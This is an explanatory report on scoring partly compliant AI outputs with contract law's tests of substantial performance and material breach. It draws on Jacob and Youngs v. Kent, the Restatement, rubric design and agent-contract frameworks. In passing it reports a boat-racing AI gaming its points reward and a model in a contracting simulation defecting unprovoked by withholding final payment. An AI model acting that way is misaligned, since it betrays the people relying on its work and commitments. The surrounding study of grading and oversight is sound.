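# Grading Partly Compliant AI Outputs by Contract Law's Tests of Substantial Performance and Material Breach

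## How contract law treats imperfect performance, and how AI outputs are scored

An AI model often does most of what someone asked but not all of it. An evaluator still has to score the result, and a developer may train the model on that score. Courts have long faced a similar question when a builder finishes a house with one defect, or a seller delivers goods that differ slightly from their description, and the court must decide whether the customer has to pay. American contract law answers mainly with two linked tests. *Substantial performance* is performance good enough to earn the price, minus compensation for the defects. A *material breach* is a failure serious enough to let the other side withhold its own performance and, if nobody corrects the failure, end the contract.

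Suppose a property manager asks a model for a notice about a water shut-off and gives eight instructions: address it to the residents, explain the reason, give the date, give the hours, include a phone number, apologise, sign it in the manager's name, and stay under 150 words. One draft fails only on length, at 158 words, and another fails only by giving the wrong date. The manager could send the first as it stands, but the second would leave residents without water on a day they did not expect. Two common scores do not distinguish between the drafts. The *satisfaction rate*, the share of requirements that an output meets, is 87.5 per cent for both. The *all-or-nothing score*, which is 1 if an output meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, is 0 for both.

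In practice, too, an AI output can earn a fair number of points and still be unusable. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes AI models attempting the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public tenders. In the judgment-writing part, some of the models' answers came close to the 50-point threshold and earned a fair number of points for legal substance, but all of them would have faced disqualification because they contained fundamental errors.

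### Jacob and Youngs v. Kent

The standard American case on nearly complete performance is *Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided in January 1921. Open Casebook's online chapter *Breach* reprints the opinions.

Jacob and Youngs, a building company, built a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. Work stopped in June 1914 and Kent moved in. The plumbing specification called for wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture", and in March 1915 Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. His architect told the builder to redo the work. By then most of the pipe was inside the walls, so replacing it meant tearing out substantial parts of a finished house. The builder did not replace the pipe and asked for its final payment. Kent withheld the last $3,483.46, which was under 5 per cent of the cost, and the builder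 sued.

At trial, the builder offered to prove that the other pipe matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The trial judge excluded that evidence and directed a verdict for Kent. An intermediate court ordered a new trial, Kent appealed, and the Court of Appeals ruled for the builder by four votes to three. It also entered final judgment based on a stipulation, so no trial court heard the evidence that the pipe was just as good. This is easy to forget because the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of contract law, includes an illustration based on the case in which the pipe's identical quality is a given fact.

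Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, conceded that a party who does less than the whole of a contractual duty has not fulfilled it. But he wrote that money can sometimes make up for an omission that is "both trivial and innocent", and that the builder need not lose the unpaid balance because of it. He accepted a finding that the wrong pipe was used because of a subcontractor's inattention. Reading pipe differed from its rivals only in the name stamped on it every six or seven feet, and by Cardozo's account Kent's own architect had inspected the pipe on arrival without noticing.

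Cardozo distinguished three kinds of promise. Breaking the first kind never excuses the other side from paying, while the second is always a condition of payment. The pipe clause belonged to a third kind, which is a condition when the departure from it is substantial and an independent promise when the departure is insignificant. He justified this reading partly by fairness, since a buyer can return a defective article but an owner keeps the house and the builder's labour in it. He also thought it matched what the parties probably meant, since people who leave the point open can hardly intend to punish a small slip with a large loss. He admitted that the resulting lines were "wavering and blurred" and that no formula could fix them. A court has to weigh the purpose of the term, the excuse for departing from it and the cruelty of insisting on it.

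Cardozo also limited the rule. A builder is not generally free to install whatever he thinks is "just as good". The parties may make every term a condition if they say so plainly. Someone who wilfully departs from the contract cannot rely on the rule. For the pipe, Kent was owed the difference in value, which was little or nothing.

Judge McLaughlin, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted the rule that a builder who had complied except for minor, inadvertent omissions might recover the price less compensation, but he thought this builder did not qualify. The house took between 2,000 and 2,500 feet of pipe. The builder's superintendent and the subcontractor's foreman checked the first delivery, about 1,000 feet, and found it to be Reading's. After that the foreman ordered pipe by length without naming a maker, and as far as McLaughlin could see from the record, nobody, including Kent's architect,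 examined what arrived. When the subcontractor later uncovered about 900 feet, all but 70 feet came from other makers or carried no mark. McLaughlin called this either intentional or so grossly neglectful that it amounted to the same thing.

McLaughlin's deeper objection was that the choice of pipe was Kent's to make. Kent had contracted for Reading pipe and was entitled to it, even if his reason was "a mere whim". McLaughlin quoted an older New York decision, *Smith v. Brady*, in which the court said that a builder has no right to put up a costlier Corinthian column when the owner has ordered a plain Doric one. The court warned that a looser rule would encourage people to break their agreements.

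Part of the disagreement is about what to count. More than half the pipe, by length, failed to meet the term, but the error was only a wrong brand name in a $77,000 house. People who grade AI outputs have the same choice. They can count an instruction about tone as one requirement or as twenty, and the same lapse will look large or small depending on the count.

A request made on a whim is harder to deal with. A user who asks for British spelling need not give a reason, and a grader who ignores the request because the text reads just as well in American spelling does what McLaughlin complained of in his dissent. Cardozo would reply that Kent still had a claim for the broken promise. But a claim for a difference in value is worth nothing when there is no difference, so the whim is unprotected unless the buyer knew to make it a condition in the contract. On this point the dissent seems to have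 the stronger argument, at least for buyers without a lawyer, and most people who type instructions to a model don't have one.

The court later refused to hear the case again. The contract had also required the builder to replace defective work, which seems to cover this situation. In a short order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), the judges treated the promise to replace the same way as the promise to install. When the defect is trivial and innocent, neither promise is a condition, and the owner's remedy is damages. McLaughlin and his two fellow dissenters joined the order.

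### Breach, material breach and the terms around them

The builder broke the contract, but the breach did not release Kent from paying. The *Restatement*, which Open Casebook also prints, likewise separates these two questions. Any failure to do what a contract requires when it is due is a *breach*, however small, and gives the other side a claim for compensation. Only a material breach also lets the other side stop performing. To decide whether a breach is material, the *Restatement* lists five circumstances for a court to weigh, beginning with how much of the expected benefit the injured party has lost.

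Substantial performance is the same test seen from the builder's side, because a builder has substantially performed when no uncorrected material breach remains. In an example from the *Restatement*, an owner agrees to pay $50,000 for a house, pays 85 per cent as the work goes along, and then refuses to pay the last $7,500 because of defects. If the defects are not material, the builder can claim the $7,500 and the owner can claim damages for the defects. If they are material, the builder has no claim under the contract, though he may still recover something in restitution for the benefit he conferred.

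A *condition* is an event that must occur before the other party's duty falls due. When the parties have expressly made something a condition, it must be met exactly, and even an immaterial departure means it has not been met. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a cargo owner promises to pay freight on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. The ship stops at another port on the way, so the owner owes no freight, even though the cargo is delivered to Portsmouth.

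Sales of goods follow a stricter rule, known as *perfect tender*. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind American sales law, a buyer may reject goods that "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". The buyer may also accept them all, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. The stricter rule makes more sense for goods because a seller can usually resell them after a rejection, which a builder cannot do with pipe inside a wall.

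*Cure* is the correction of a defective performance while there is still time. A material breach usually suspends the other side's duties before it ends them. During that interval the party at fault can correct the defect, though it still owes compensation for the delay. *Damages* are money paid to compensate for a breach. Courts usually measure them by the cost of finishing the job properly, but there are exceptions, such as Kent's pipe.

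FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, an extract from a legal encyclopedia, says that substantial performance is the usual test of whether a party has done enough, and that the law requires literal compliance only with express conditions. It adds that nobody who bargained for one thing can be compelled to take another, a point McLaughlin made when he argued unsuccessfully against the substantial performance rule.

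Contract law can give AI graders a set of questions and a way of attaching consequences to the answers, but not a ready-made threshold. According to a construction-law treatise chapter on the website of the law firm Faegre Drinker, the common law has no adequate standard for deciding when a breach is material, although every dispute over ending a contract depends on it. A wrong decision can be expensive. In one case the chapter describes, the US government ended a $632,000 contract for the contractor's default, and a court held that it had no right to. The government had to pay that contractor $585,000 and could not recover the $701,000 it had paid another firm to finish the work, so it spent more than twice the original price.

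### Rubrics, judges and rewards

For an AI model, the nearest thing to a contract is its *specification*, which is everything an output is supposed to satisfy, including the user's request, the instructions of the operator (the business that has built a product on the model) and the developer's own rules of behaviour. Each separately checkable requirement is a *term*, and a term can be as specific as a requirement for Reading pipe. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against the behaviour rules that developers publish. One of OpenAI's rules at the time was that a refusal should typically be a single sentence containing a brief apology and a brief statement that the model cannot help. Anthropic's models did well on OpenAI's rules overall but poorly on this one, because many of their refusals were long and came with commentary. The adherence score doesn't measure whether a long refusal is a serious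 failure or a minor one, like using a different brand of pipe.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with weights, for grading an output. A *judge* is the person or model that decides whether the output meets each criterion. Developers and researchers now often use a language model as the judge because people can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents that operate a computer, instructs its judge to fail every clause by default and to give credit only where it has seen the evidence itself, with no credit for effort. An agent that satisfies four clauses out of five gets between 0.60 and 0.80, and the judge may not round up. If the judge finds clear evidence of cheating, the whole score falls to zero. This last rule is a *gate*, meaning that one designated failure cancels the credit for everything else, much as the detour to another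 port cancelled the freight.

Some rubrics record degrees of failure. In *SolveEdit* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, the judge marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail, and a partial pass earns half credit. The rubric scores what the edit must accomplish separately from what it must leave untouched, so a model that removes a lamp post as asked but smudges someone's face loses credit only under the second heading. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models stick to an assigned role, and its judge classifies behaviour under each principle as full adherence, partial deviation or "clear breach".

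The scale in *RoleFUZZER* uses legal-sounding terms, but it measures how clearly an output violates a principle, regardless of how much that principle matters to the user. An unambiguous violation is a clear breach, so the builder's failure to use Reading pipe would count as one. A court deciding whether a breach is material asks how the failure affected the benefit the other side expected from the whole exchange. The property manager's two drafts each contain one unambiguous violation, so only the materiality test distinguishes them.

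Scores are used to evaluate AI models and to train them. In *evaluation*, a score measures how good a model is, which helps people choose a model or decide whether to release one. In *training*, scores are used to change the model. Reinforcement learning, the training method discussed here, assigns each of the model's outputs a number called the *reward* and adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026), people and AI systems usually assess outputs during training against a list of specifications, typically written by the developer, and the developer repeatedly refines the model.

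A scoring mistake does different harm in evaluation and in training. An evaluator who gives the wrong-date notice 87.5 per cent misleads whoever reads the result. A developer who uses 87.5 per cent as the reward teaches the model that a wrong date is no worse than eight surplus words. The warning that McLaughlin quoted, about encouraging people to break their engagements, is like the training case because it concerns what builders will do next time and has little to do with what this builder deserved.

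### From incomplete contracts to legal alignment

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare instructing an AI system to writing a contract. They start from a standard idea in economics, the complete contingent contract. This would state what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and so would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the wishes of the person who hired it. Nobody can write such a contract, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and some events are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what the parties would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop or the peas arrived rotten.

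Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. It is supposed to give the right value to every action in every situation, but its designers cannot think of every situation. They give the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by circling among the targets and never finished the race. They call this sort of misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts, customs and shared norms supply the missing terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to build systems that can draw on similar support.

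They also note where the comparison is weak. A human agent has their own interests and needs a reason to put the employer's first, whereas an AI system in principle shares the goal its designer sets. A flawed reward function brings the conflict back, because the system then scores well on its stated reward even where that reduces what people value.

The theory of incomplete contracting fits the grading problem with one adjustment. The theory is mostly about contingencies that a contract fails to cover, but Kent's contract expressly specified the pipe and omitted the consequence of using the wrong one. Cardozo filled that gap by presuming what reasonable parties would have wanted. Instructions to a model are usually incomplete in the same way. The property manager stated the date and the word limit equally clearly but didn't indicate that one mattered far more than the other.

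Later work has taken the contract idea in two directions. One treats a contract as economists do, as a schedule of incentives to design in advance. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework and replaces it with an explicit optimisation problem between a principal and an agent. This line of work makes little use of the law of breach.

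The other direction draws on law itself. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that studying how judges should decide cases and trying to make AI conform to human values share a structure, since both try to shape the future decisions of powerful actors by writing and interpreting language. Kolt and colleagues turn this into a research programme with three branches. AI systems could follow the content of legal rules, they could use legal methods of interpretation, or their designers could borrow legal concepts as a "structural blueprint". Grading by materiality belongs to the third branch, where Kolt and colleagues discuss agency law, the fiduciary's duty of loyalty and shareholder rights, but not breach of contract or its remedies.

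Other researchers have built contracts for AI agents, which come closer to contract law. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), an operator attaches a "completion contract" to each task, such as copying a file to another site and confirming that it arrived. The contract includes a condition that a machine can check, a deadline and a recovery plan, and the system releases the agent's report only after a verdict of "Fulfilled". If a recovery step runs, the checker must verify the result again. In legal terms this is an express condition with a chance to cure, and performance that falls slightly short does not satisfy it. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a broader protocol for deciding whether an agent met its obligation and what payment should follow. The protocol can record the loss a failure caused and send instructions about fees and penalties to a payment system.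 Its central guarantee is that no payment of any consequence may rest on evidence weaker than a minimum set in the agreement. It leaves the settlement policy attached to each obligation to set how bad a failure must be before the agent forfeits its fee.

The closest related work is ContractSim, a simulation from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). AI agents negotiated supply contracts, such as weekly catering, and in a separate test carried out a set of prepared contracts over eleven simulated weeks. A game counts as a defection if it contains any violation. Playing the customer against a supplier that kept its word as long as the customer did, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83 per cent of turns before any defection by the supplier, but defected without provocation in 90 per cent of games. It typically withheld the final payment once all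 the goods had arrived. The two percentages describe the same conduct, and neither measures how much money the supplier lost. The simulation allows a clause that reduces the next payment after a short delivery, which is close to the remedy for an immaterial breach, but the agents never included one in the main negotiation runs.

Searches of the AI literature up to December 2026 found no work that applies the material breach test to scoring AI outputs, though they did not cover law reviews separately. The mapping below is therefore this report's own, drawn from the literatures on contract law and AI, and neither courts nor AI developers have endorsed it.

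| Contract law | Grading an AI output |
|---|---|
| The contract | The specification |
| A promise in the contract | A term, matched by a criterion in the rubric |
| An express condition | A gate |
| The price less damages | A reduced score |
| Refusal to pay after a material breach | A failing score, whatever else the output got right |
| Cure | A corrected output |
| The court | The judge |

The analogy is weakest on payment. Kent's final payment of $3,483.46 was for work that people had already done and could not take back, and much of Cardozo's leniency came from that. A model loses no wages when a grader rejects its output, so much of the case for leniency doesn't apply. Any remaining leniency has to be based on what the user can still do with the output.

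## Sorting instructions into strict conditions and ordinary terms

A grader should decide how strict each term is before seeing any output. A grader who has already read a likeable draft will be tempted to conclude that its errors never mattered much. Similarly, under the *Restatement*, a court deciding whether the parties made something a condition looks at the risks as they stood when the parties signed, and ignores the loss that one side later suffered. The court considers that loss only later, if it is deciding whether to excuse a condition that has failed.

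Take a clinic that is moving to 40 Mill Road and will open there on 1 March. Many of its patients read only Spanish. The manager asks a model to write a notice to patients, and the clinic's standing instructions to the model also apply. Together they contain eight terms:

1. Give the correct address and opening date.
2. Do not name any patient.
3. Write in Spanish.
4. Include the clinic's phone number.
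5. Use at most 200 words.
6. Include the exact slogan, "Cerca de usted" ("Close to you").
7. Keep the tone friendly.
8. Put the headings in bold.

Term 2 comes from the standing instructions and the other seven from the manager. The model can read the clinic's correspondence, so a patient's name might get into the notice. All eight terms are plain instructions, with no wording that ranks them.

### How a term becomes a condition

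No particular wording is required to create a condition, although "on condition that", "provided that" and "if" are the usual signals. Courts give great weight to what the parties were trying to achieve. But when the wording is clear, the result can be severe, as in the 1995 New York case *Oppenheimer & Co. v. Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co.*, reprinted in Open Casebook.

Oppenheimer wanted to sublet the 33rd floor of a Manhattan office building to another firm. They agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" Oppenheimer delivered the landlord's written consent to some construction work by a deadline they later extended to 25 February 1987. Oppenheimer's lawyer telephoned that day to say the landlord had consented, but the written consent arrived 23 days late. A jury found that Oppenheimer had substantially performed and awarded it $1.2 million. The Court of Appeals, which had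 decided Kent's case 74 years earlier, overturned the award because the parties had used the unmistakable language of a condition.

Oppenheimer had relied on Kent's case. The court answered that Cardozo had expressly left parties free to make a term a condition by saying so. It added that Oppenheimer, unlike the builder, had given the other firm nothing that Oppenheimer could not take back. The developer of Oppenheimer's new offices had also promised to cover Oppenheimer's loss if it failed to sublet the old ones.

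Even when the words plainly create a condition, its purpose can justify a looser reading. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, an insurer covers burglary of a safe only if the burglar leaves visible marks of force on every door he enters by. The burglar picks the lock of the outer door and punches out the lock of the inner one. If the insurer wanted the marks only to protect against fraudulent claims, the damage to the inner door is enough and the condition has occurred. A grader can read instructions the same way. Someone who demands a page number for every quotation probably wants to find the passage, so a section heading should be enough for a web page without page numbers.

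When the wording leaves real doubt, courts generally avoid reading it as a condition, mainly to prevent *forfeiture*, which means losing the agreed payment after doing work in reliance on it. Two of the *Restatement*'s illustrations use the same phrase and reach opposite results. In one, a mining company hires an engineer to help reopen a mine for $10,000, a reasonable fee, "payable as soon as the mine is in successful operation". The mine never reopens, but the company still owes the fee after a reasonable time because the phrase only sets a date for payment. In the other, the owner of an untested process takes $5,000 in advance and agrees to a further $15,000 on the same wording, although $10,000 in total would be reasonable. The circumstances show that he accepted the risk of failure, so he gets nothing more when the process fails.

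A second preference matters more for AI outputs because a model controls nearly everything that an instruction asks of it. The rule against forfeiture doesn't help a performer who controls the event, and for such events the *Restatement* prefers to read doubtful words as a promise. If a contract says that the buyer will select goods before 1 September, a late selection is a breach, but the seller can end the contract only if the breach is material. In the clinic example, "use at most 200 words" is therefore an ordinary term unless the manager says that a longer notice is no use to her.

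A model has no payment to forfeit, so the case for making few terms strict conditions has to rest on the user's interests. That case is still good, because an unnecessary condition can lead a grader to reject a draft that the user could have used and, after a long agent task, waste hours of computing that someone paid for.

Emphatic wording doesn't reliably show that an instruction is a strict condition, because people type "must" or use capital letters even when they would forgive a failure. A stated consequence, such as "if you can't confirm the date, don't send the notice", is a better sign. Graders can also confuse a precise term with a strict one. The manager wants the exact slogan, so a version with one word changed fails term 6. But "exact" only describes what counts as performance, not what should follow from a failure. The Reading pipe clause was precise too, and the court did not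 treat it as a condition.

Courts also tend to read doubtful wording against whoever drafted it. This makes sense for a benchmark, whose designers had time to write a clear rubric, so graders should read an ambiguous criterion in the model's favor. It makes much less sense for a request that a user typed in a hurry.

Finally, a court can excuse a condition after it has failed, if enforcing it would cause a forfeiture out of proportion to the interest it protected. The *Restatement* illustrates this with a version of Kent's contract in which every payment is expressly conditional on Reading pipe. A court could still let the builder recover. It could also excuse the builder for finishing repairs on 2 October when the condition required them by 1 October. But a court cannot excuse a condition that was a material part of the exchange. For example, it cannot excuse someone for being a day late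 in exercising a five-year option to buy land, because that would give him a longer option than he bargained for.

A grader has less need for this exception, and a gate will not deter much if the judge can waive it whenever the result seems harsh. It is better to choose few gates and enforce them.

### When strictness is the default

The default rule is substantial performance for building contracts and the stricter standard of perfect tender for sales of goods. *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery* (New York State Senate, 2014) applies perfect tender to both the goods and how the seller delivers them. The two exceptions are instalment contracts, which follow a more forgiving rule, and contracts in which the parties have agreed in advance to limit the buyer's remedies.

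Some AI outputs resemble goods in this respect. Suppose a business asks a model to turn an invoice into a data record for its accounting program. If the model leaves out one closing bracket, the program can't read the record and the business has nothing it can use. By contrast, an essay with one clumsy paragraph is still usable. When a program will read the output, graders should therefore be strict by default, at least about the terms the program depends on. They can treat other faults as ordinary defects, such as a badly worded description of the goods in a record that the program reads correctly.

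The waste from starting again also matters, as it does for goods. A model can produce another invoice record in seconds, so rejecting a bad one wastes almost nothing. An agent that has spent six hours reorganising a company's files is closer to the builder whose pipe is already in the wall, except that the customer bears most of the loss. Work of that length also tends to arrive in stages, and a grader could borrow from the instalment exception by applying a strict rule to each data file and a looser one to the whole project.

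### Hard and soft constraints

Several frameworks for AI agents require the person who writes the specification to do this sorting. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract with preconditions, invariants (things that must stay true throughout), governance policies (such as limits on spending and tool use) and a recovery procedure. The invariants and policies each have hard and soft versions. A single hard violation is a breach, but the framework tolerates a soft violation if the agent recovers within a set number of steps. Under contract law, both would be breaches, and only the hard violation would carry the harsher consequence.

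The framework calculates the share of hard constraints that an agent satisfies at each turn, but only a share of 1 counts as compliance. An agent that satisfies nine out of ten is as non-compliant as one that satisfies none. Over a whole session, the probability that the agent satisfies every hard constraint at every turn must be at least *p*, which the developer chooses. "Hard" therefore refers to how much a violation counts, not how rarely it happens. If the developer sets *p* at 0.95, an agent can violate hard constraints in as many as one session in twenty and still meet its contract.

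Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use four levels of severity. Their system checks an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to run a program or fetch information, against written rules before each call goes through. Each rule that the system can enforce at that point carries one of these levels:

| Level | What happens when a call violates the rule |
|---|---|
| Hard stop | The system blocks the call and ends the run |
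| Soft block | The system blocks the call and lets the agent try again, but ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts |
| Block and warn | The system blocks the call with a warning, but allows it if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged |
| Tolerate | The system records a warning and the run continues |

Under "block and warn", the system treats an identical second attempt as a deliberate override. A contract lawyer would find this odd, because it lets the party who owes the performance waive the term. This approach is reasonable only for rules that the author expects to be wrong occasionally, and it is dangerous for all others.

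Elkoussy and Perez tested the two middle levels on seven models, using artificial arithmetic tasks with up to 50 required tool calls. "Block and warn" raised compliance for five of the seven. "Soft block", which ended a run after three violations of the same rule, made three models less compliant than they were with no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.596 with no enforcement, 0.867 under "block and warn" and 0.530 under "soft block", because an agent can't correct itself after its run has ended. Each setting treated the enforceable rules alike, so the experiment did not test whether sorting them helps, but it does show that making every rule strict can reduce compliance.

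Strict rules pose two further problems for agents. First, some violations cannot be established until the work is over. For example, if an agent must eventually cite every source it finds, nobody can say it has broken the rule while it is still writing. Second, stopping an agent can cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez point out that an agent halted halfway through a transaction may leave a system in an inconsistent state, whereas Kent could withhold his last payment without damaging the house. The specification for an agent that acts on live systems must therefore define what should happen after a condition fails. Sometimes the safest course is to finish the job and call a person.

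*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) separates the classes by how reliably an agent must comply. In its sample contract for approving product reviews, the agent may never alter a customer's text and must pass every repeated trial of that rule. Rules about the quality of its decisions require a pass rate of 95 per cent. An undecided result counts as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule the evaluator leaves it out of the calculation and reports it separately. This treatment of undecided results is a sensible addition to the legal scheme. A grader who can't tell whether a name in the clinic's notice belongs to a patient should fail the notice, while one who can't decide whether the tone is friendly should leave tone out of the score and report it as undecided.

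Song uses a hypothetical example to argue for keeping the classes apart. A new version of an agent raises accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent but fails 4 per cent more often on a compliance boundary, such as not leaking personal data. The release would pass if it were judged on a single combined score, even though the people running the system would reject it.

These frameworks set out what follows once a rule has been put in a class, but give little guidance on how to choose the class. Song says the owner of the business process should approve the intended behaviour, with help from experts in the field. That seems right for the clinic, where the manager knows which mistakes patients will forgive and the engineer who set up the model probably does not. The manager can use the legal tests to decide which class a rule belongs in.

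### Terms that the user cannot waive

AI developers' own rules sort instructions differently, by who may override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor application developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A user can change the default tone just by writing in a certain way, but has to ask explicitly for a departure from the default of truthfulness. The October 2026 revision kept this structure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

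*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts. The Spec is still the only source of rules at the highest level, but in explaining what that level is for, OpenAI now stresses exposure of private personal information and violations of applicable law, and says less about physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this change is a mistake, but it brings the clinic's second term close to the main purposes OpenAI gives for its strictest rules.

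A rule's authority is still only a rough guide to its strictness. Truthfulness is a default that the user can override, yet a false opening date would ruin the notice. The rule about one-sentence refusals in *SpecEval* came from the developer, but a refusal two sentences too long hurts nobody. A grader who copied the strict conditions from a table of authority levels would misclassify both rules.

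Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's revised Spec has a related provision against getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action. Microsoft's rule implies that an honest failure is better than a finished task that broke the rules. An express condition can't produce that ranking, because it treats every failure the same way. The cargo owner whose ship stopped on the way to Portsmouth owed no freight, and would have owed none if the ship had never sailed. A gate likewise gives zero both to a notice that names a patient and to an empty page.

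Contract law is least helpful with rules that protect outsiders. The party protected by an ordinary condition can waive it. In another of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a tenant's duty to pay rent depends on the landlord first clearing some property from the premises. Once most of it is gone, the tenant says that he will pay anyway, and the landlord no longer has to meet the condition to collect the rent. The clinic's manager can likewise accept 208 words, but she can't waive the rule against naming a patient, because the privacy at stake is the patient's.

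Compensation fails for the same reason. In theory, Kent could have collected the difference in value between two kinds of pipe, but if the notice reveals that someone is a patient at the clinic, lowering the model's score does not compensate that person. The legal rule on excusing conditions doesn't help either, because courts applying it weigh only the interests of the two parties.

Limits that come from outside the contract are a better legal comparison. According to the opinion in *Oppenheimer*, a court may refuse to enforce a condition on public policy grounds, and a clinic owes its patients confidentiality regardless of the instructions it gives its software. A grader should therefore add to the specification terms that protect outsiders, even if nobody in the conversation wrote them down, and should normally treat them as conditions.

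The condition should be defined narrowly. Otherwise, every remote risk to a stranger could become a reason for scoring zero. Naming the clinic's doctor does not break term 2. Naming a patient who has agreed to appear in the notice shouldn't break it either, because the patient, unlike the manager, can waive the protection.

### Silent terms and conflicting instructions

No specification lists everything the user wants. The manager did not say that the notice should be free of spelling mistakes, or even that it should tell patients the clinic is moving. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, and a grader has to use similar judgment.

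Language models seem to be good at this. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay people recovered the term about half the time, practising lawyers 59 per cent and language models 88 per cent. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 per cent accurate when it was unusual. A model acting as judge can probably infer the clinic's ordinary expectations, but will do worse with a manager who has unusual preferences. The study tested whether readers could recover what a term said, but a grader also has to know how much the user cared about it.

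In contract law, when a court adds a condition that the parties didn't write, substantial compliance is enough, because the court can adjust its own condition to avoid hardship. Likewise, a grader who adds an unwritten term should weigh how serious a failure is instead of automatically rejecting the output, unless the term protects a third party.

The grader should settle conflicts between instructions before sorting them. OpenAI's *chain of command* gives priority to the instruction with the higher authority. If the manager had asked the model to thank a patient by name, the standing instruction would have prevailed. The grader should then delete the manager's request from the list, so that the model doesn't lose credit for obeying the standing instruction.

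### The clinic's terms and four possible notices

The clinic's eight terms fall into three classes. Any failure of a *condition* is enough to reject the notice. Failure of an *essential* term would normally defeat the notice's purpose, but the grader still considers how bad the failure is. The remaining terms are *ordinary*.

| Term | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct address and opening date | Essential | Patients need both to find the clinic |
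| 2. No patient named | Condition | Protects people who are not party to the request |
| 3. In Spanish | Essential | Many patients read nothing else |
| 4. Phone number | Ordinary | Patients can find it elsewhere |
| 5. At most 200 words | Ordinary | The manager gave no reason why a longer notice would be useless |
| 6. Exact slogan | Ordinary | Precise, but with no stated consequence |
| 7. Friendly tone | Ordinary | A matter of degree |
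| 8. Bold headings | Ordinary | The manager can add them in seconds |

Terms 1 and 3 are debatable. A notice with a completely wrong date fails whether the grader treats the date as a condition or an ordinary term, so there is a case for making it a condition and skipping the weighing. But a strict condition would also reject a notice for smaller slips that arguably depart from the instructions, such as writing "40 Mill Rd" or leaving an English word like "parking" in a Spanish sentence. Someone grading thousands of notices by machine might accept those rejections in exchange for a quick check, but the manager has only one notice to send and should not accept them.

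Term 5 would become a condition if the notice had to fit a text-message system that rejected anything over 200 words, for the same reason as the bracket in the invoice record. The instruction's wording would be the same, so the manager would have to tell the grader about the system.

Suppose the model produces four notices:

- **Output A** has 208 words and meets every other term.
- **Output B** gives the right address but says that the clinic opens on 8 March, a week late. It meets every other term.
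- **Output C** thanks a patient by name for suggesting the new site. It meets every other term.
- **Output D** leaves out the slogan, sounds like a tax demand and has plain headings. It meets the other five terms.

Sorting is enough to reject Output C, which failed a strict condition and can't make up for it with good Spanish. The grader still has to weigh the other three. Outputs A and B each miss one term out of eight, but the term B misses is essential and the one A misses is ordinary. Output D misses three ordinary terms, and the grader can't tell from the classification whether three small failures add up to a serious one.

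## Judging whether a failure is material

Outputs A, B and D broke only essential or ordinary terms, so the grader has to decide how serious each failure is. A court deciding whether a breach is material considers five circumstances, usually called factors, which the *Restatement* lists in section 241:

- (a) how much of the benefit it reasonably expected the injured party will lose
- (b) how well money can compensate for that loss
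- (c) how much the party at fault will forfeit if the breach counts as material
- (d) how likely the party at fault is to cure the failure
- (e) how far that party's behaviour meets standards of good faith and fair dealing

The American Law Institute wrote this list for courts deciding whether one side may stop performing. Its official comments, which Open Casebook prints with the section, describe the factors as circumstances to consider, not rules. The factors have no set weights, and a court can find a breach immaterial even when one of them suggests otherwise. Only some of the reasons behind the factors apply to a model's output, so a grader should check the reason for a factor before using it. Good faith concerns why the failure happened and how honestly the performer behaved, and the comments treat it as significant but never conclusive.

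### Lost benefit

The rule on material breach protects each side's expectation of an exchange, so courts give great weight to how much of that exchange the injured party will lose. In building cases, they ordinarily treat structural defects as particularly significant. A grader can ask how far the output, used as it stands, would fall short of the user's purpose. Of the five factors, this one applies best to AI outputs, because it concerns the recipient's loss, which is the same whether a builder or a model did the work.

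Jurors in New Jersey hear mainly about this factor. The model instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Claims of Breach* (1998) tells them that a defendant has substantially performed if a good faith effort achieved the "essential purpose" of the contract and gave the plaintiff its "fundamental benefits". The full list of factors appears only in a footnote. Someone grading the clinic's notices could likewise start by asking whether they achieve their essential purpose, which is to tell patients, in a language they read, where to go and from what date.

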